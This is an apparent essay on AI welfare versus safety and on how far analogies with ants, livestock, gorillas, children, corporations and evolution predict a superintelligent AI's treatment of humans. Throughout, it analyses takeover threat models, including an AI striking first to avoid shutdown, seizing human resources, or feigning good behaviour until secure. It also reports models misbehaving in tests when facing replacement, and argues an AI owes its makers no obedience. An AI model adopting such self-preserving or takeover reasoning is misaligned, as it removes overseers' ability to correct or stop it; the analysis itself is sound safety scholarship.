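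Robert Long, Jeff Sebo and Toni Sims (2025) address this conflict in *Is there a tension between AI safety and AI welfare?* To keep people safe, developers confine, watch, deceive, alter and shut down AI systems. Doing these things to a person would usually be wrong. Long and colleagues conclude that the tension between safety and welfare is moderately strong. They recommend looking for measures that serve both and planning how to handle the conflicts that remain.

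Even the plan to reward simulated AIs has this problem. Matolcsi insists that every being in the simulations should end up glad to have existed. A permanently miserable AI might therefore infer that makers with such principles would never have simulated it, so its world is real and it could kill people without losing a reward. Matolcsi would keep the moral rule anyway, and hopes that such an AI is unlikely.

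### Would an AI owe its makers anything?

Schwitzgebel and Garza reject the view that an AI owes its makers obedience, or at least its life if they want it back, because it wouldn't exist without them. They imagine parents who have a child only on the condition that they may painlessly kill him whenever they like. Even if the child has some happy years that he would otherwise have missed, this doesn't give his parents the right to kill him.

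Gratitude is a weaker basis for a debt, and it usually depends on somebody having meant to help. A company that builds an AI to make money isn't building it for the AI's sake. If the company will also try to remove the AI's goals, the AI has even less to be grateful for. The AI may still have a duty not to kill people, but that duty wouldn't depend on who made it.

A duty protects people only if the AI cares about duties. An indifferent AI could agree that it had a duty to its makers and still cover their farms with solar panels. It therefore matters more whether an AI would be likely to care about its makers in particular. Christiano lists having been created by a civilization as one reason an AI might care slightly about it, for better or for worse.

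### Does treating an AI as an enemy help to make it one?

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith's essay series *Otherness and control in the age of AGI* (2024) discusses how people should approach such an unfamiliar mind. To show that being gentle with something doesn't make it safe, Carlsmith recalls Timothy Treadwell, who loved grizzly bears and spent many summers among them in Alaska until one killed and ate him. But he doesn't conclude that people should meet AI only with fear, because an AI might matter morally, and people who distrust every mind that doesn't share their values may come to want control over everything. He would like humans to keep the tolerance and respect for boundaries that they would want from a powerful AI.

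Human hostility could help make an AI an enemy in two ways. An AI that expects an attack has a reason to strike first, and a model trained on stories about AIs fighting humans may imitate them. An AI's makers have some influence over both, because the AI can learn from how they treated earlier systems and what they wrote about them.

But this influence has limits. An indifferent AI wouldn't resent bad treatment or grow fond of people who treated it well. Kindness could reassure an AI that would attack only out of fear, but not one that wanted the land people live on. Makers who can't tell which kind of AI they have need to be able to defend themselves without constantly threatening it.

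This question of prudence is separate from what makers are morally allowed to do. If Bryson's advice succeeded and people owed their AIs nothing, a company would do no wrong to an AI by deleting it, but announcing the plan to a system capable of resisting might still be foolish. Conversely, people who owed an AI a great deal could still be entitled to stop it from killing them, even if it wasn't to blame for its goals. But because they had put it in that position, they might have to accept some extra burden to spare it, for example by pausing it instead of deleting it.

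Some measures might be both kind and prudent. In November 2025 Anthropic promised to keep the weights of all the models it had publicly released for as long as the company exists, partly because some of its models had misbehaved in tests when they faced replacement. Storing the weights costs little, and if retiring those models turns out to have wronged them, it may still be possible to correct that. Storage would probably do less to reassure a misaligned AI with plans of its own, unless that AI expected somebody to run it again and let it carry them out.

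## How far can comparisons with animals, children, states and evolution be trusted?

Nobody has dealt with a superintelligent AI, so people often compare it with something familiar. They say it would treat us as we treat ants, or outgrow us as children outgrow their parents. The philosopher Kenny Easwaran, reviewing a book on analogy, observes that arguments from analogy are much weaker than deductive or statistical ones, and that people tend to use them in fields they don't yet understand well. AI is clearly one of those fields, but some analogies are much better than others.

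### What makes an analogy a good argument

Someone who argues from analogy starts with two things that are alike in some known ways and infers that a further feature of one probably belongs to the other too. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Analogy and Analogical Reasoning* (2013) gives the example of a pharmacologist who noticed in 1934 that a new drug made mice curl their tails into an S, as morphine did. He guessed that it might also have morphine's narcotic effects, and the drug turned out to be a good painkiller.

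Counting similarities is a poor way to judge an analogy, because many similarities have nothing to do with the conclusion and some count against it. For example, microbes live in frozen Antarctic lakes, so simple life might exist on Mars. Mars is more like Antarctica today than it was 3.5 billion years ago, when it was warmer. But cold makes life harder, so the comparison gives us less reason to expect life on Mars now than in the past.

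The philosopher Mary Hesse proposed in 1966 that an argument from analogy is good only if the known similarities are causally connected to the conclusion and the two things are not known to differ in any essential property or cause. Her test rules out some good arguments, including every analogy in mathematics. In *By Parallel Reasoning* (2009), Paul Bartha proposed a more flexible test. The similarities must be clearly connected to the conclusion in the familiar case, and no known difference may break that connection in the new case.

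Which differences matter in a comparison depends on the conclusion drawn from it. The same comparison might help predict whether an AI would want our land but be useless for predicting whether it would fear us.

### Ants

When somebody suggests that a superintelligent AI might trade with people, a common reply is that people don't trade with ants. In *We Don't Trade with Ants*, Grace (2023) thinks this reply is wrong about why people don't. Ants could do plenty of useful work, such as cleaning pipes, digging tunnels for cables or chasing other insects off crops. She estimates that a colony of a million could live on 2 kilograms of food a day, costing about $3, and could sweep the floor of a small cafeteria for about $5. The colony would eat far more than it swept up, but it might still be cheaper than a human cleaner.

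People can't make deals with ants because the two can't communicate. People can't tell ants what they want done or offer to pay for it, and ants may not have the memory to keep a promise for five minutes. Even one simple message would help both sides. If people could tell the ants in a kitchen that leaving would keep them safe, nobody would need to poison them.

We don't trade with ants because we can't talk to them, but an AI can talk to people. Grace also points out that ants can do many things people can't, while AI may eventually do everything people can. It might then have less use for us than we would have for talking ants, even allowing for comparative advantage.

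Communication also affects how dangerous people are. People can threaten an AI, offer it terms or surrender to it, and ants can do none of these things to us.

Low intelligence doesn't make a creature harmless. Mosquitoes are no cleverer than ants, but the malaria they spread kills roughly 600,000 people a year. A common argument uses the ant comparison to conclude that people would be no danger to a superintelligence, because they are as far below it as ants are below people. Even if the gap is that large, the conclusion doesn't follow. Ants are harmless because they lack the means to do us serious harm, and people may have the means to do serious harm to an AI.

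| What ants can't do to humans | Could people do it to an AI that isn't yet secure? | Could they do it to a secure one? |
|---|---|---|
| Switch them off | Yes, if they control its power or its computers | No, because it has its own power and many copies |
| Read their plans | Partly, because developers can read its messages and interpret some of its internal activity | Probably not |
| Build a second human to fight the first | Perhaps, if they still have enough chips | No, if it controls the chip factories or guards people well |
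| Stop work that humans need to stay alive | Yes, while it needs human workers | No |

Any one of these abilities could make people dangerous to an AI, however stupid they seemed to it, so the comparison does not show that people would be harmless.

The comparison with ants may hold for an AI that is already secure. But it can't show that people are harmless, because we would have to know that they can't do any of the things in the table before we could know that the comparison applies. It is more useful for imagining what might happen next. People rarely go looking for ants to kill, but they build roads over ants' nests without checking. Soares fears something similar from an AI that wants the resources people live on.

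### Horses and cows

In the 1910s the United States had more than 20 million horses and mules. By 1960 it had about 3 million, because tractors and cars did their work more cheaply. Owners bred fewer because the animals were no longer useful enough to be worth feeding, not because anyone was afraid of them.

Farmers stopped keeping horses for work once tractors could do it, and an AI that kept people only for their work would have the same reason to stop keeping them. The comparison is fairly good for people who can't hurt the AI and whose work it no longer needs, but much worse for people who still have some power. Unlike horses, which didn't know what a tractor would mean for them, people could see their replacements coming and might try to shut down the AI first. The AI would therefore have to deal with that danger before it could do without them.

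Horses have become more common in the United States since 1960, mainly because people enjoy riding them. Affection can therefore protect animals that have lost their economic value. But that affection depends on human psychology, and we don't know whether an AI would have anything like it. The comparison could still hold, but the assumption that an AI would feel this way about humans is unsupported.

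Cattle are more relevant to the question of danger. A bull can easily kill a farmer, but farmers keep more than a billion cattle because they are useful and guarding them takes little effort. Farmers reduce the danger by putting up fences, removing horns and breeding from calmer animals. An AI might make the same choice about people, but people would be harder to guard because, unlike cattle, they can study their restraints and tell each other about the weak points. Being useful can also give little protection, since farmers look after cattle well enough to make a profit and then slaughter most of them young.

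### Gorillas, sparrows and an owl

The computer scientist Stuart Russell calls one worry about AI the "gorilla problem". According to the Taipei Times (2024), the ancestors of modern gorillas gave rise to the human line about 10 million years ago. Gorillas are physically stronger, but humans developed bigger brains and came to dominate the world. If power follows intelligence, people who build a superintelligent AI might end up in the gorillas' position.

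Intelligence and power are connected. Transpolitica's *The Control Problem* lists tools, numbers and cunning as the ways people overcome stronger animals, and an AI might have all three. But humans with brains like ours lived for hundreds of thousands of years before they could endanger gorillas as a species. An AI would probably need much less time because it could start with most of what people have written down, but it would still have to get machines and materials.

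Gorillas are a poor guide to the threat humans could pose to an AI, because gorillas never had a chance to prevent the rise of humans. In *Human Compatible* (2019), Russell compares the arrival of superintelligent AI to the arrival of a superior alien civilization, and notes that people have some say over AI.

People endangered gorillas by clearing forests for farms and hunting the animals for meat, not out of fear. The comparison therefore gives more support to the worry that an AI would take our resources than to the worry that it would strike first. Russell's argument for the second worry, in *Artificial Intelligence and the Problem of Control*, is much the same as Omohundro's about the chess robot and does not depend on the comparison with gorillas.

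Bostrom began *Superintelligence* with a parable about sparrows who decide to find a young owl and train it as their servant. A few think they should learn to tame an owl before they bring one home. Bostrom writes that nobody knows how the story ends.

The parable's ending is fairly easy to guess because real owls eat sparrows. An AI would have no natural appetite for people, so the parable is a poor argument that it would kill them. It is a better argument for learning how to control something before you create it, which would be sensible even if the owl were clumsy rather than predatory. The parable also illustrates that vulnerability can be temporary, since the sparrows could easily hurt an owl chick but not an adult. Unlike a chick, though, an AI might understand that it was vulnerable and behave well until it no longer was.

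### Parents and children

Children often become stronger and better educated than their parents, and hardly any of them kill their parents. This is partly because of their upbringing and partly because humans evolved to form close attachments. Parents and children also have little reason to fear each other.

The comparison with raising children may hold for AI to some extent. In *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn*, Pope (2023) argues that the way people learn during their lives is a much better guide than evolution to the values an AI will pick up in training. He and Belrose have also argued that AI should be easy to control. They reason that society is very good at teaching people its values, and that developers have more control over an AI than parents have over a child because they can alter its weights. Bowkis (2025), in *Does AI pose an existential risk by default?*,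 replies that even a small failure rate would be serious in something so powerful. Bowkis adds that people with normal values still do wrong if the incentive is large enough, as when politicians take bribes.

The lack of shared biology is harder to overcome. In 1931 the psychologists Winthrop and Luella Kellogg began raising a baby chimpanzee, Gua, alongside their own son. In nine months she learned many human habits but never to speak. A similar upbringing can have very different results in a different kind of brain. Present AI models have learned language far better than Gua did, but that doesn't show they have learned to care about people equally well.

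The comparison also fails on the parents' side. Parents could easily kill a baby, but almost none of them want to, so $w$ is tiny. An AI company, by contrast, may retire a model as soon as it has a better one, and a model whose predecessors had all been replaced this way would have good reason to fear the company.

Babies show that a less intelligent being can influence a more intelligent one without threatening it. A baby can get an adult out of bed several times a night because the adult already cares about the baby. Humans would have no such influence over an AI that was indifferent to them.

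### States and corporations

The AI researcher Geoffrey Hinton has warned that we lack examples of more intelligent things being controlled by less intelligent ones. Bowkis replies that states and large corporations are examples. They combine the knowledge and skills of many people, so they can do things no individual could, and people still control them, though imperfectly.

Bowkis adds that a few individuals can control such an organization only by getting a similarly powerful one to act against it, as when one state imposes sanctions on another or the European Union passes laws that bind social media companies. By analogy, people might control powerful AI systems by setting them against each other. In one proposal, two AIs debate a question, each tries to expose the other's lies, and a human judges the result. Bowkis admits that people might not be able to judge a debate between two AIs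 much cleverer than themselves.

But people can also control states and corporations from the inside, because these organizations consist of people. Soldiers can refuse to fire, and employees can talk to journalists. A corporation also can't make decisions much faster than its managers can meet. An AI doesn't consist of people, although one that depended on human workers would have a similar weakness until it no longer needed them. Using one powerful AI against another could still work, but somebody would have to control the second one, as with Vermeer's hunter/killer systems.

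Ants and gorillas pose little threat to people, but people can do serious harm to corporations. A government can fine a corporation, break it up or close it down, and the corporation usually responds with lawyers and lobbyists. So an entity can have a lot to fear and still not attack, if it has better ways to protect itself. But this restraint depends on the corporation having no hope of defeating the government by force. The East India Company had its own army and went on to rule much of India. The bargaining model of war is an attempt to explain why states, which also have armies, sometimes fight even when a deal would leave both sides better off.

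### Evolution and humans

Evolution favoured humans who left many descendants, but modern humans use contraception. Some writers on AI safety infer that training could likewise produce an AI whose goals differ from what its makers rewarded. They also point out that human abilities increased enormously in a very short time by evolutionary standards. They expect AI to make a similar leap, called the "sharp left turn", and fear that methods for keeping it safe would then fail.

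Pope argues that the human leap had a special cause, which was that humans began to use culture to pass on some of what they learned. Other animals learn throughout their lives, but nearly all of that learning is lost when they die. If a brain updates itself twice a second, it makes about 1.2 billion updates in a 20-year generation. Pope estimates that even if only a ten-thousandth of what people learn reaches the next generation, culture advances about 100,000 times faster than evolution.

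AI developers put most of their computing power into one long training run. They don't train billions of separate learners and then throw away what each has learned, so they have no comparable waste to eliminate. Pope imagines a car company whose cars explode because it uses landmines as hubcaps. Other companies could learn almost nothing about their own cars from these explosions.

In *Response to Quintin Pope's Evolution Provides No Evidence*, Zvi Mowshowitz objects that, by this standard, we would have to throw out most arguments from past cases, since their mechanisms rarely apply directly to AI. Pope answered that he was rejecting two things: the use of the human leap as evidence for an AI leap, and attempts to rescue evolution as a guide to other aspects of AI. *“Sharp Left Turn” discourse*, a later review of the wider debate, traces part of the disagreement to different assumptions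 about how closely people will supervise AI.

Pope is essentially applying Bartha's test, and if his explanation of the human leap is right, that leap is poor evidence for an AI leap. Such a leap could still happen, and Pope accepts that AI could improve quickly by doing AI research itself. People's use of contraception also remains a real example of evolution producing minds that don't want what it selected for. Pope would object that AI training differs too much from evolution for this example to show how likely the same outcome is in AI.

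Evolution has no foresight. When people stopped having so many children, it could not notice and then retrain them or shut them down, so they had no reason to fear that it would. The comparison therefore can't help us predict whether an AI would attack developers who could stop it. But AI training does resemble evolution in that developers shape a model's goals only indirectly, so they may not know when they need to shut the model down.

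### Choosing the comparison

One essay answers Bostrom's parable with other pairs of species. It imagines learned bees in 10,000 BC worrying about what humans might become. They would be right that humans could destroy them, but wrong to expect it, because humans came to value bees for pollinating crops. In Ethiopia, gelada monkeys let wolves wander among their young, and the wolves leave the young alone, apparently because both species benefit. The essay also mentions jellyfish, which people mostly avoid, and plankton, which they mostly ignore. It concludes that a misaligned AI would probably cooperate with us, avoid us or ignore us.

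The examples are real, but different examples lead to different conclusions. The table includes two less comforting ones: rainforest animals, which the essay mentions, and smallpox, which this report adds.

| Compared with humans | What humans do | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| Bees | Protect many of them | They pollinate crops |
| Jellyfish | Mostly avoid them | Avoiding them is easier than killing them all |
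| Plankton | Mostly ignore them | People rarely notice them |
| Rainforest animals | Destroy their homes | People want the land |
| Smallpox virus | Wiped it out, but keep samples in two laboratories | It was deadly and people found a way to end it |

Anyone who compares people to bees has already assumed that people would be useful to the AI, and comparing them to smallpox means assuming that they would be dangerous and useless. The smallpox comparison is the most relevant to danger, but it is also flawed, because a virus, unlike people, can't agree to stop doing harm.

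The essay tries to avoid this problem by counting species. Far more live alongside humans without disaster than humans have wiped out, so it argues that the same will probably be true of AI. But most of those species never wanted anything that humans wanted. Most species of large land animals in Australia and the Americas died out after humans arrived, although researchers disagree about how much the climate contributed. We can't conclude much from either count until we know which group people would belong to.

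The essay also argues that greater ability makes it easier to avoid or cooperate with others as well as to destroy them, so we have no reason to expect a more capable AI to be more destructive. The essay is right that ability alone doesn't determine how destructive an AI would be, but its conclusion doesn't follow, because greater ability might make some of these options much easier and others only slightly easier. As humans became more capable, they became much more dangerous to the animals whose land they wanted.

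Comparisons have steered serious decisions before. According to the Rockefeller Foundation, the Johnson administration's 1965 debate about Vietnam was largely a contest between comparisons with earlier crises. An official who saw Vietnam as another Munich would expect concessions to encourage more aggression. Someone who saw AI the same way might want to attack it early, whatever it had done.

Matthijs Maas collected 55 metaphors for AI in *AI is Like…* (Institute for Law & AI, 2023), including an alien, a brain, a slave, a weapon and the next stage of evolution. He sorted them by whether they concern what AI is, how it works, how people relate to it, what they use it for or what side effects it has. He argues that metaphors can influence every stage of policy, including which inventions get funding and how judges apply old laws. In copyright cases, for example, artists have described image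 generators as collage tools, which makes copying seem obvious, while defenders of the generators have compared them to an art inspector who only takes measurements.

A metaphor can influence people's opinions without determining them. Maas cites a 2011 experiment in which people read about crime described as either a beast or a virus. Those who read about a beast were more likely to recommend policing and punishment, while those who read about a virus gave more weight to measures like those used in public health. But most people in both groups still preferred policing and punishment. The experiment was about crime, so it is only indirect evidence about AI.

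Research on AI metaphors grew quickly in 2025, according to the blog Making Science Public (2025), which also found that the metaphors had shifted since the previous year. *From tools to thieves* (2025) collected metaphors from the public, partly because people often struggle to describe their views of AI when asked directly in a survey. *The Mirror and the Black Box* (2026) argues that metaphors affect whether people trust AI too much, fear it needlessly or fail to guard against its risks. These findings don't establish which metaphor is accurate. A person who calls AI a tool may never ask what it might do to avoid being switched off.

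### What comparisons can still do

A single example can refute a claim that something always or never happens. States and corporations refute the claim that people can't control anything more capable than an individual. The eradication of smallpox refutes the claim that powerful beings always ignore weak ones. These examples don't have to resemble AI closely, because the claims they refute cover every case. But they show only that something is possible, not that it is likely.

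Comparisons can also suggest mechanisms to investigate. Charles Darwin wrote that the analogy with farmers' selective breeding made natural selection probable "in some very slight degree", and he then checked whether natural selection explained a large number of facts. A comparison with cattle might lead us to ask how much effort an AI would need to guard people, and one with corporations might lead us to ask what else the AI could do to protect itself. But the answers depend on the AI's goals and on what people can do to it.

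A comparison can also mislead researchers for years. Some nineteenth-century physicists thought atoms gave off light as tuning forks give off sound, so they searched the spectrum for the patterns that vibrating forks would produce. Quantum theory later gave a completely different explanation.
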